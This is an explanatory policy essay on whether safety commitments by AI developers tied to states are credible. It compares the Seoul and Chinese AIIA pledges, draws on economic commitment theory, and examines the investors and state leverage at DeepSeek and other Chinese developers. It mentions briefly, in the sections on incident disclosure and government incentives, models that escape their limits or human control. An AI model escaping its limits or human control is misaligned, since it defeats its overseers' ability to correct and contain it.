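# Whether safety commitments are credible from AI developers tied to state industrial systems

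## State-linked developers and the promises they have made

AI developers publish safety commitments, promising to test their models for dangerous capabilities, hold back models that prove too dangerous, report incidents and admit outside testers. Outsiders find it hard to judge how credible these promises are, especially when the developer depends on a government for money, chips or permission to operate. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with state investors, published a policy on 3 December 2026 that requires an internal ethics committee to approve its more capable models before they are released for public download, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). Anyone who builds on those models has to decide how much to trust the policy.

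刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, remarked that it remains to be seen whether companies will strictly keep safety promises they wrote themselves, especially where safety and commercial interest conflict. This doubt applies to any developer, but a government with power over the company also has its own interests. Officials may make a promise more credible if they punish the developer for breaking it, or less credible if they want the model released quickly. Which is more likely depends a good deal on the kind of power the government has.

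### Kinds of tie

A state-linked developer is an AI developer that depends heavily on a government for resources, capital, customers or permission to operate, whoever owns it. The ties between them can take four forms. A government may own all or part of the developer. It may control resources that the developer cannot easily get elsewhere, such as advanced chips, electricity, data or large orders. The law may require officials to approve a model before its public release, or a chip before it crosses a border. Founders or managers may also have personal or party ties to people in power, through a seat on a state advisory body, a Communist Party committee inside the company, or access to a head of government. These personal ties are the least documented of the four. Officials who control chips or licences may be able to halt a company's work even though they lack the power to vote and appoint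 directors that shareholders often have.

AI developers are tied to states in different ways and to different degrees. The most closely tied are companies that the Chinese state controls through ownership, such as the telecoms groups China Mobile and China Telecom. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute with government backing, is nearly as close to the state. In July 2025 it ran a session of the World AI Conference jointly with a Shanghai district government, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. The chairman of G42, the Abu Dhabi AI group, is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. Z.ai, a Beijing developer formerly named Zhipu, has taken money from city government funds as well as from Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, according to MLex (2025),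 a regulatory news service.

DeepSeek moved along this range within a year. State investors supplied about 27% of its second funding round in 2026 and only 2% of its first, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which relayed figures from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. China Mobile and China Telecom are among the new investors in the registration records described by Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). Second-round investors put their capital into a holding partnership and received no voting rights, as 郑 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. The state's hold looks slight judged by ownership alone, but the invitations DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, received to meet Premier Li Qiang and President Xi Jinping suggest a closer tie. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) report in *How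 Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that he received them in the weeks after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

Alibaba is a listed company with private shareholders, and it is exposed to the state more through regulation than ownership. China's market regulator fined it 18.2 billion yuan in 2021 for abusing its dominance in online retail. Mistral, the French developer, counts the state investment bank Bpifrance among its shareholders. OpenAI has had political backing for its computing supply. President Trump announced Stargate, a private infrastructure venture that pools resources from OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle (Singer, 2025, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*). Anthropic is nearer the independent end of the range but still has ties to the state, since the US Defense Department awarded it a contract worth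 up to $200 million in July 2025.

"Chinese" and "state-linked" therefore mean different things, although one of the four ties is nearly universal in China. In 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of public AI services, issued rules for generative AI services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that providers must register their models and pass a security assessment before launch. Almost any Chinese company with a public chatbot thus needs the state's permission. The other ties vary a great deal. Kai-Fu Lee, a former Google and Microsoft executive, founded 01.ai, and Alibaba and Tencent back MiniMax, whereas China Mobile is state-owned. Using "Chinese" as shorthand for "state-linked" would leave out the developers in Abu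 Dhabi and Paris, and might also lead readers to assume that the state's voting power in DeepSeek is proportional to its investment.

### What the two pledges require

Many of the leading developers have signed at least one of two voluntary collective pledges. The British and South Korean governments announced the first, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (or Seoul commitments), at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Seventeen Chinese companies signed the second, the AIIA commitments, in December 2024 through China's AI Industry Alliance (AIIA). The alliance is a consortium of technology firms and universities that dates from 2017, according to New America's *Translation* (2019).

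The alliance takes guidance from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and its secretariat is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the same ministry. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general, according to CnAISDA's *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025). Singer argues that the ministry's backing gives the promises particular weight, and that earlier work by AIIA groups, including a 2019 self-discipline pledge, laid the groundwork for binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signs such a pledge may reasonably expect parts of it to become law.

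English texts of both pledges appear in AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) and AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024). They differ on these points:

| Subject | Seoul commitments | AIIA commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Define when a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain the choice and give examples | Set "realistic safety risk baselines" |
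| Withholding a model | Do not develop or deploy it if safeguards cannot keep risk below the threshold | No such promise |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures) | Internal and external, for severe and novel threats | Before each release or update, by specialist testers; no mention of outsiders |
| Transparency | Publish a safety framework and report on how it works in practice, with exceptions | Disclose safety measures and each model's abilities, limits and risks |
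| Data and infrastructure | Protect unreleased model weights; guard against intruders and insiders | Detailed duties on training data, user data, penetration tests and emergency response |
| Open-source release | No specific clause | Take "appropriate safety measures" |

Under the core Seoul commitments, a developer assesses the severe risks its models could pose, then sets a risk threshold, the level of capability or risk at which it must apply safeguards or stop. It also states which safeguards it would use and what it will do if a model reaches the threshold. If nothing brings the risk back below the threshold, signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each signatory agreed to describe all this in a published safety framework by the following summit, in France in February 2025.

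Each developer sets its own risk threshold and judges for itself whether the remaining risk falls below it. Signatories may also change their approach later if they say so publicly and give reasons. They may withhold information that would increase risk, and commercial secrets whose disclosure would do more harm than good to society. They should still share what they withhold with "trusted actors", including their home governments, which may also advise on the thresholds. This gives a company that is independent of its government an outside check by a body that can see the withheld information, but a government that is also a shareholder or large customer has a stake in the release it is checking.

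AIIA signatories make looser promises on dangerous capabilities. In the Chinese wording, they agree to set risk baselines that fit "actual needs" (实际需求), but they don't specify what a company must do when a model passes one. The tests they promise focus on understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law, which are mostly matters of reliability for customers. A separate research commitment covers "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, but it only requires companies to study such risks, not to hold anything back. The AIIA text is the more demanding of the two on data and infrastructure.

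Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive to a government that wanted to show it was embracing AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. This is conjecture, though the July 2025 revision gives it some support. CAICT led the revision and released it through the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions that represents China in international talks on AI safety. According to Concordia AI, the first five commitments did not change. The sixth now includes a duty to assess and prevent misuse in high-risk settings and no longer mentions agents and robots, and a seventh, on international cooperation, was added. The revised text still has no threshold that would stop a release.

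Descriptions of the AIIA pledge do not always match its text. Zhang and colleagues quote signatories as promising "alignment checks" and continuous testing throughout a model's life, but neither phrase appears in the AGORA translation or the 2025 bilingual text. The phrases are therefore a poor basis for saying that a company has broken the pledge.

### Who signed

Accounts of how many Chinese companies signed the Seoul commitments differ mainly because the list grew. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) names 16 original signatories, of which one, Zhipu (now Z.ai), was Chinese. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation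 Institute, a research body of the Abu Dhabi government, from the United Arab Emirates. On 7 February 2025, nine months after the Seoul summit and days before the French one, the British government added more organisations, as the update note on its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) confirms. MLex identified them as Nvidia, Magic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai, bringing the total to three Chinese signatories out of 20.

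All three also signed the AIIA commitments. The other 14 companies on the Chinese list were Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, ByteDance's cloud unit Volcano Engine, DeepSeek, Fourth Paradigm, Huawei, iFlytek, Megvii, 360, SenseTime, Tencent, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary. Some names are hard to recognise in AGORA's English version, where DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest" and MiniMax under its registered name, Xiyu. Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE had also joined by July 2025. Shanghai AI Laboratory is on neither list, although it published a risk framework with Concordia AI that month for other developers to adopt.

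Which text a company signed matters when someone accuses it of breaking a promise. Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai have promised, in the same words as OpenAI and Anthropic, to withhold a model whose risks they cannot contain. Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek signed the AIIA text, which contains no such promise, although DeepSeek undertook in its own policy of December 2026 not to release a model with unacceptable risks. The split between signatories does not strictly follow state ties, since G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, both state-linked, accepted the stricter text from the start.

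### Three ways to check a promise

Outsiders can check whether a developer is keeping its promises in three main ways. In a safety framework, the developer states in advance what it will test for and how it will respond to the results, so outsiders can later compare its conduct with its promises. Incident disclosure means telling a regulator or the public that a model caused harm, nearly did, or escaped its limits, which shows where the precautions failed. In third-party evaluation, a body that the developer does not control examines the model or the developer's practices.

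Of the two pledges, only the Seoul one commits its signatories to publish a framework. Neither commits them to disclose incidents. Seoul signatories will "work toward information sharing" and encourage outsiders to report flaws, while AIIA signatories will set up emergency procedures for their infrastructure, which a company can follow without telling anyone. A developer could therefore keep either pledge in full without disclosing a serious failure, though a law might still require it to.

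Seoul signatories accept external red-teaming and agree to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing their models. The AIIA text has no equivalent, but CAICT said in July 2025 that it would use disclosure and testing to put the Chinese commitments into practice. By then its website had short summaries of 43 common practices, which Concordia AI found too generic to reveal much about individual companies. CAICT does test models and has published some unflattering results. In November 2025 it reported on 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family and rated two of them high risk, according to Zhang and colleagues. No developer controls CAICT, so its tests count as third-party evaluation, but that doesn't show that it is independent of the ministry above it, which also guides the alliance whose members CAICT tests.

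## What makes a safety promise believable

Developers make most safety promises before they are hard to keep. They become hard to keep when a finished model has exceeded its risk threshold, a rival is close to releasing something similar, and investors or officials want a launch. A credible commitment is a promise that outsiders can reasonably expect the developer to keep under those conditions. Economists and political scientists have studied such promises since the 1950s, mostly in connection with wage talks, royal debts and wars. They have repeatedly found that having power can make it harder to give a believable promise.

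### Binding oneself

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1956) imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe him when he says he will go no higher. The buyer can strengthen his position by giving up some of his freedom to pay more. He makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller can see this and so has reason to believe him.

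Schelling also saw that the buyer's bet with a third person could fail, because the seller can offer that person a modest sum to release the buyer. The commitment is therefore strongest when the third person is hard to reach or has little reason to agree. A government that receives a developer's promise to withhold dangerous models is in a similar position. The developer can reach it easily, and if officials want the model for the army or an industrial plan, they have their own reason to release the developer from its promise.

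Companies more often bind themselves through the law. In Schelling's words, "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise", because few people would lend to a company that no court could hold to its word. The Seoul and AIIA commitments are voluntary, so their signatories mainly pledge their reputations. Such a pledge works only if outsiders know what the developer promised and can see what it did.

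Schelling's example of a failure is the Economic Cooperation Administration, the US agency that ran the Marshall Plan. In 1950 it announced that European countries with sound policies would get more aid and the others less. The plan was hard to believe because the agency had not settled the base figures, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything. The AIIA promise to set risk baselines according to "actual needs" has the same defect, since almost any baseline could satisfy it. Schelling's remedy was to tie promises to visible acts and split them into small steps.

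### Rulers who can rewrite the rules

If a developer's promise depends on its government's willingness to enforce it, outsiders also have to judge whether the government will keep its word. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, studied that problem in seventeenth-century England, where the Stuart kings were short of money and had the power to seize it. In 1604–05 the Crown borrowed £111,891, nominally for one year, and still owed £20,363 in December 1609. It borrowed just under £100,000 in 1617 and took eleven years to repay it. James I sold the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to sell only a fixed number, but he sold more, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220. The kings also dismissed judges who ruled against them, including Chief Justices Coke and Crew.

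Lenders grew wary, and the Crown came to rely on loans it extracted by threat. According to North and Weingast, a ruler can win trust either by behaving well for long enough to earn a reputation or by accepting constraints that leave no room to break the rules. They thought reputation alone had rarely worked, because European rulers were often at war and a ruler fighting for survival cares little about the loans he may want in ten years. AI policy could run into the same difficulty. A government that sees its lead in AI as a matter of national survival will probably care less about its reputation for enforcing safety rules, and it may well take that view just when models have become most dangerous.

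After the Revolution of 1688, Parliament required the Crown to get its assent before changing the terms of loans, gained the power to audit spending, and stopped the king from dismissing judges at will. It also granted him enough tax revenue to reduce his need to cheat. Government borrowing rose more than tenfold in nine years.

Historians dispute how much of this the Revolution explains. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012) reports critics' arguments that the main reforms came gradually before 1688, and that neither interest rates on government debt nor the protection of property improved sharply afterwards. The paper itself credits a different set of constitutional reforms. The English case is therefore better evidence that unchecked rulers struggle to borrow than that any particular check solves the problem.

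American AI policy has also changed quickly in 2026. On 2 June an executive order asked companies to submit their models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before general release. The testing period was reportedly cut from 90 days after lobbying. OpenAI then limited its release of GPT-5.6, reportedly at the government's request. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes this as a volatile shift towards "ad hoc government control". A developer whose safety promise depends on such rules cannot tell outsiders what they will be when its next model is ready.

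### When a developer would keep its promise

A simple condition brings these arguments together. A developer that weighs only its own gains and losses keeps a promise when

C < p × S + R

C is the cost of keeping the promise, such as the profit lost by delaying a model. p is the chance that someone able to punish the developer discovers a breach, and S is the penalty. R is the loss the developer expects if customers, staff or others stop trusting it.

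The product of p and S comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people offend when they expect to gain more from crime than from other uses of their time and resources. In the condition above, doubling the penalty deters as much as doubling the chance of discovery. Becker noted that people with experience of the courts commonly believe the chance of conviction matters more than the severity of the sentence. If they are right, inspectors deter more than the product of p and S implies.

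R comes from a theory of markets without courts. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, modelled firms that can pass off poor goods as good ones for one period, after which every customer knows. A firm selling at the competitive price will still cheat, because it makes no surplus on future sales and so loses nothing when they stop. It stays honest only if its price is far enough above the costs it could recover by leaving the business. Money spent on a brand helps, because the firm cannot recover it elsewhere.

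A developer that is in a price war or gives its models away may have little to fear from its customers if it breaks a safety promise. Customers would also have to find out about the breach, and few could tell that a developer had skipped testing whether its model can help with biological weapons.

The figures below are constructed, with R set at zero.

| Constructed case | C | p | Penalty applied | Expected penalty | Promise |
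|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary enforcement | 100 | 0.5 | 250 | 125 | Kept |
| Lenient state | 100 | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | Broken |
| State inspectors, full penalty | 100 | 0.9 | 250 | 225 | Kept |
| State inspectors, lenient state | 100 | 0.9 | 100 | 90 | Broken |

The lenient state applies only 40% of the penalty because the rest would hurt its own project, but its inspectors have enough access to the company to find 90% of breaches. State ties can thus strengthen or weaken a promise's credibility, and a developer may well have both kinds of tie. In this example the inspectors don't make up for the leniency, because officials who find 90% of breaches must apply more than about 44% of the penalty for the promise to hold. Officials who find only half must apply more than 80%.

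Governments also affect how much a developer loses by keeping a promise (C). According to Chatham House, a national security directive of 5 June 2026 required US agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. A company that had promised such limits would lose government business by keeping its word. Officials can lower C by holding every competitor to the same rule, so that a developer that delays a model does not lose its market to a rival that releases without delay.

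State ties can also weaken a penalty if the firm expects the state to cover it. In *The Soft Budget Constraint*, Kornai (1986) described a firm as having a soft budget constraint when another institution, typically the state, will cover its overspending through subsidies, tax exemptions or easy credit. The more likely the firm thinks a rescue is, the softer the constraint. Kornai was writing about spending in general, but a fine is also a cost. If the developer under ordinary enforcement expects the state to cover 60% of any fine, the penalty it fears falls from 250 to 100, and it breaks the promise even though the regulator would charge the full amount.

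If a developer expects the state to rescue it, that expectation is enough to make penalties less of a deterrent, whether or not a rescue ever comes. The state doesn't have to own the firm, since a private company that supplies the army may also think the government would never let it fail. Data on violations would be needed to show how often state-backed firms actually disregard penalties. Regulators do sometimes penalize companies that need their permission to operate, as Alibaba's 2021 fine shows, though that was not a safety case.

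### What a signal is worth

Outsiders rarely know the values of C, p, S and R, so they have to judge a developer by what it does in public. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the theory of costly signals to AI. It defines these signals as statements or actions for which the sender will lose political standing, reputation or money if it backs down.

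The report uses four types of signal from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. A company can tie its hands by publicly committing to test its models. It can sink costs at the start, for instance by building test facilities, or take on instalment costs that fall due later, such as ongoing verification of its systems. It can also take on reducible costs, which come at the start but which it can partly recover over time. CSET's examples of these include investment in models that are easier to interpret.

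Sunk and instalment costs fit CSET's definition poorly, because the sender bears them whether or not it keeps its word. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why this matters if the United States wants to convince rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive state would gain more than a restrained one by calming its rivals until it had the lead, so it would accept any sunk cost that a restrained state would. The same reasoning can apply to companies. If a safety framework helps to win a licence or a government contract, a developer that plans to ignore the framework has as much reason to write one as a developer that plans to follow it.

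Suppose, as a second example, that half of 200 developers are sincere, meaning they would keep their promises under pressure. If 90% of the sincere developers and 80% of the insincere ones publish a safety framework, then 170 frameworks appear, and 90 of them come from sincere developers. Seeing a framework therefore raises an outsider's estimate of the chance that a developer is sincere from 50% to only about 53%. Now suppose that 90% of sincere developers pass an audit but only 20% of insincere ones do. Of the 110 developers that pass, 90 are sincere, so a pass raises the estimate from 50% to about 82%.

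The audit is informative because most insincere developers fail it. If a lenient auditor passed 60% of them, a pass would raise the probability that a developer is sincere only to 60%, so it matters who chooses the auditor. Lacking a framework is stronger evidence here than having one, since only a third of the developers without one are sincere. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) similarly advises regulators to look for signals closely associated with robust assurances of good conduct.

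Withholding a finished product is harder to fake than writing a safety policy. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic had concluded that the model's cybersecurity skills made a broad release irresponsible, and it gave access to selected technology partners instead. An insincere developer would probably have been less willing to give up the sales, so the decision is better evidence of sincerity than a written framework. But Anthropic still kept some customers for the model, and it may have gained from the attention.

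A single decision is also weak evidence about later ones. Patell and Guest describe a "type shift" problem, in which decision-makers change their aims or others replace them, and a "power shift" problem, in which penalties that look large today become trivial compared with the gains from much more powerful AI. If C in the constructed table doubled to 200, ordinary enforcement would no longer hold the developer to its promise, but state inspectors with the full penalty still would.

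### Who receives the promise

A developer may give the same promise to its own government, to the public and to people abroad, and these audiences differ in their power to detect and punish a breach. A government can often see test results that the developer keeps from everyone else. It may also be able to fine the developer, withdraw its licence or cut off its supply of chips. But it can waive a promise the developer made to it alone, and the public may never find out.

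The public usually has weaker tools than a government for holding a developer to its promises. Customers can leave, employees can resign or talk to journalists, and in some countries people can sue. But a developer cannot get out of a public promise by persuading one official. It would have to explain itself to many people with different interests, or hope that none of them noticed.

Promises to foreigners tend to be the hardest to enforce. Suppose, in another hypothetical case, that foreign authorities have a 0.1 chance of discovering a breach and could impose the same penalty of 250 by restricting access to their markets. The expected penalty is only 25, while keeping the promise costs 100, so the developer keeps it only if it also expects to lose more than 75 in trust and sales by breaking it. A developer with few customers abroad might break this promise but keep an identical one to its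 ministry.

A government might punish a state-tied developer for embarrassing the country by breaking a safety promise, but foreigners cannot count on that. Schelling thought that public opinion might constrain democratic and totalitarian governments to different degrees, which could make promises from democracies more believable. Patell and Guest are unsure that American voters would punish leaders for breaking promises to foreign adversaries, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit. But they cite a survey experiment whose author concluded that the prospect of such punishment can make assurances credible.

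Foreigners may also begin with less trust, even in a private company. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, as an extension of American state power. In the hypothetical audit example, an outsider who was initially 20% confident that the developer was sincere would be about 53% confident after the developer passed the audit, compared with 82% for someone who started at 50%.

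### Why state ties might weaken or strengthen a promise

The main argument that state ties weaken safety promises is that the government has its own stake in the developer's success. A regulator without such a stake may be slow or understaffed, but stopping a release does not harm its own weapons programme or industrial plan. Officials with a stake will probably be most lenient about the most capable models, because they want those most and the developer would find them the most expensive to withhold. They can also settle the matter in private, so that outsiders see neither the breach nor that it went unpunished. Wanting a good reputation may not restrain them, since the Stuart kings wanted future loans and still broke the terms of their existing ones.

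One argument that state ties strengthen promises is that little holds an independent developer to its word. Without effective law, it fears only the loss of trust, and by Klein and Leffler's reasoning competition can shrink that loss to almost nothing. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, drawing on earlier work by Askell and colleagues, describes a collective action problem in which even well-meaning companies may be unable to afford better practices if their rivals do not adopt them. A government can require all of them to adopt the practices and send inspectors to check. A developer that needs a ministry's approval to release a model has also given up a freedom in Schelling's sense, whereas Seoul signatories can change their approach as long as they publicly explain why.

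This second argument works only if the government wants the developer to keep its promise, which is more plausible for some risks than for others. Officials have strong reasons to fear a model that could escape human control or help terrorists at home, but less reason to stop one that would mainly harm people abroad.

It also matters whether anyone can overrule the officials. In North and Weingast's account, the constraints of 1688 helped the English government borrow enough to fight a major war against France, because lenders trusted it more once Parliament could stop it from breaking its promises. By the same logic, a powerful government that answers to independent courts or a legislature could make a developer's promise more believable than the developer could on its own, while a ministry that nobody can overrule might add little.

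## How governments hold AI developers through power, chips, money and data

To hold a developer to a safety promise, a government needs something it can credibly threaten to take away. Electricity, chips, capital, data and public contracts can all serve this purpose, though some are much easier to withdraw than others. Supplying them also gives the government a larger stake in the developer's success.

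### Electricity and chips

Three inland Chinese regions, Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, have offered to cut cloud providers' power bills by up to 50%, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China. The discount goes to whoever runs the data centre, so Alibaba, which has its own cloud business, could collect it directly. A start-up that rents computing gains only if its provider passes the saving on.

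Companies choose sites partly for cheap power, and before they build they can make regions compete for them. Once they have built, they cannot easily leave, and officials could threaten to stop discounting their power. But data centres in these regions were running at only 20–30% of capacity in 2025, so officials need tenants and would probably not risk losing one over a skipped safety test. They would also bear little of the harm, since the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack could be anywhere. Local officials who offer cheap power therefore have a motive to be lenient, although they usually have no say in whether a model is released.

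Chips give a government a stronger hold, because a developer cannot train its next model without them. Chinese developers depend on two governments for chips. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced ones, and in January 2025 the Commerce Department put Z.ai on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send the company American technology. Beijing favours chips made in China. Luong writes that data centres with subsidised electricity often use domestic chips, which suggests a strong preference but doesn't establish that Beijing requires them.

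A US House committee that investigates the Chinese Communist Party claimed in November 2026 that Beijing wants "control of the full AI stack", according to *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial-scale fraud* (2026). If so, officials need impressive models that run on Chinese chips, and blocking one would set back their plan. For the same reason, a leading developer might doubt a threat to cut off its chips completely, while a threat to give it fewer chips next year would be more believable.

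The cost of chips also pushes developers towards state capital. DeepSeek doubled its target midway through its second funding round, partly because Nvidia's best chips kept getting more expensive, according to 财经网's *梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which cited The Information.

### DeepSeek's investors

In November 2026, company records showed that DeepSeek's main company had a new shareholder, a partnership called Hangzhou Chengyan, with 17.265% of its shares. Thirty-one partners had joined the partnership. They represent fewer than 31 separate investors, since the battery maker CATL came in through three funds, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地*. Multiplying a partner's share of the partnership by 17.265% gives its indirect share of DeepSeek:

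| Investor | Share of partnership | Indirect share of DeepSeek | State-backed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 9.57% | 1.65% | No |
| CATL (three funds) | 9.57% | 1.65% | No |
| China Mobile | 7.65% | 1.32% | Yes |
| CITIC Securities | 7.65% | 1.32% | Yes |
| 砺思资本, a venture firm | 7.17% | 1.24% | No |
| China Telecom | 2.87% | 0.50% | Yes |

Most of the others are companies that might use or supply DeepSeek. They include the internet firms Meituan, NetEase and Xiaohongshu, the phone maker Vivo, the appliance maker Midea, the carmaker Geely and the chip designer GigaDevice. The rest are mainly investment firms such as IDG, Boyu and Legend Capital.

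Press reports name five state-backed investors: the three in the table, the investment bank CICC and the insurer China Life. They do not give a full count, which would depend on whether to include companies with state shareholders, such as the chipmakers SMIC and CXMT, which reportedly invested too. State investors provided 27% of the 105.5 billion yuan second round, or about 28.5 billion yuan ($4.3 billion). In the first round, in June, the national AI fund put in about 0.98 billion yuan. If each investor's share of the partnership is proportional to what it paid, the second-round state investors together hold about 4.7% of DeepSeek.

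These investors have no votes. Liang Wenfeng keeps control through Hangzhou Chengce, a company in which he owns 99%. It is the managing partner of both Hangzhou Chengyan and the similar partnership that holds first-round investors. Hangzhou Chengce's share of Hangzhou Chengyan fell from 83.33% to 0.0001% when the new partners joined, as 郭 reported in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (2026), but it still runs the partnership. *Built and Owned* (2026), a report by WireScreen, a firm that traces Chinese corporate ownership, put Liang's economic interest in DeepSeek's main company at 81.6% in August 2026. The second round would have diluted that to about two-thirds if he sold nothing.

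The national AI fund is an exception because it bought its DeepSeek shares directly. WireScreen put the fund's stake at 0.28% and described it as the only outside holding with a vote. The stake is far too small to block a decision, but direct shareholders of a Chinese limited company can normally inspect its accounts and board minutes. The fund may therefore know more about DeepSeek than investors who paid ten times as much.

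Liang therefore has the final say over whether DeepSeek keeps to its new risk policy, even if state investors disagree. The ethics committee that approves releases draws its members from the company's own teams, and the reported terms give state investors no formal way to overrule it.

Investors without votes can still refuse to fund the next round, and they have reasons to want both speed and caution. DeepSeek has hired CITIC Securities, one of its new investors, to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market. It reportedly plans to file by the end of 2026 and list in 2027. Holding back a flagship model during those months could lower the share price. But commercial investors in the June round reportedly agreed not to sell for five years, which gives them some reason to fear a disaster that would ruin the company. The new state investors would have the same reason if they accepted similar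 terms.

### State money in other Chinese developers

State capital is harder to see at Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models. WireScreen found no government body among the 13 direct shareholders on the company's share register, but when it traced each fund back to its own investors, it found 18 government bodies with a combined 18.1%. The largest was the national pension fund, with 7.4%, and the smallest was a district office, with 0.1%. Yicai Global (2026) reported in May that China Mobile and the Beijing AI Industry Fund had also invested. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, still held 51.8% in August.

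The 18 bodies probably have different interests. A pension fund invests across many industries, so an AI disaster would also hurt its other holdings. A city fund that invested to bring jobs and a famous company to the area has more reason to want quick releases. But their stakes are so small that none would gain much by paying to monitor the company's safety work, and each can hope that another will do it.

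Regulators can also influence these companies without owning them. Many Chinese start-ups set up a holding company abroad, usually in the Cayman Islands, to take foreign investment. StepFun, a Shanghai developer with state investors, dismantled that structure in April 2026 under regulatory pressure, and Moonshot is reportedly considering doing the same. Without a foreign holding company, a developer may find it harder to raise money from investors whom Beijing cannot influence.

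### Public data and state customers

Developers need good training data, which the Chinese state both supplies and restricts. The National Data Administration opened a registration platform for public data in March 2025, and the government funds large open datasets, according to Luong. But data security law limits the data that apps such as WeChat and Alipay may share with other developers. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, complained in the *People's Daily* in April 2025 that China's best data remained "fragmented and scattered".

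Governments have little leverage through a dataset that a developer already has, because officials cannot take back what a model has learned from it. They have more leverage through data that is continually updated, such as records from factories, hospitals and public services. A developer that loses access to new records will gradually fall behind rivals that still receive them.

The state is also a customer. Because Chinese consumers are less willing to pay for software, the government subsidises access to models and the purchase of licences. In August 2025 the State Council set targets for the use of AI in industry, science and public services. Officials who have to meet these targets will want models to be cheap and available soon.

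The same official will not want a model that gives patients the wrong dose or leaks citizens' records, because those failures would be visible and blamed locally. State customers therefore have good reason to enforce promises about reliability and data protection, the areas where the AIIA commitments are most detailed. Whether a model could help someone abroad build a weapon has little effect on how well it serves a hospital in Hangzhou.

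### The unwound sale of Manus

Manus is an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, began in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. After the American investor Benchmark led a $75 million funding round in 2025, the company closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore. The move allowed the company to avoid US restrictions on investment in Chinese AI firms, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). Meta bought the company in December 2025 for more than $2 billion.

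In 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus. The Chinese government cited national security, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). By June Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus, according to Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026). In August Manus told some users that it would delete data they had created since the sale. The founders then took back control, and Tencent was in discussions to become the largest shareholder, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026).

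The order worked even though Manus had no Chinese offices left for officials to close, so they must have had some other leverage over the founders or Meta. A government that can reverse a completed $2 billion sale could presumably also make a developer keep a safety promise. Beijing reportedly wanted to keep Chinese talent and technology out of American hands, and there is no sign that product safety was a factor.

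The order may still have affected which safety promises applied to Manus. The sale had put Manus inside Meta, which had signed the Seoul commitments and so promised to withhold dangerous models, but Beijing reversed it. Tencent signed only the looser AIIA text, and its pledge would not automatically bind a company in which it only holds shares.

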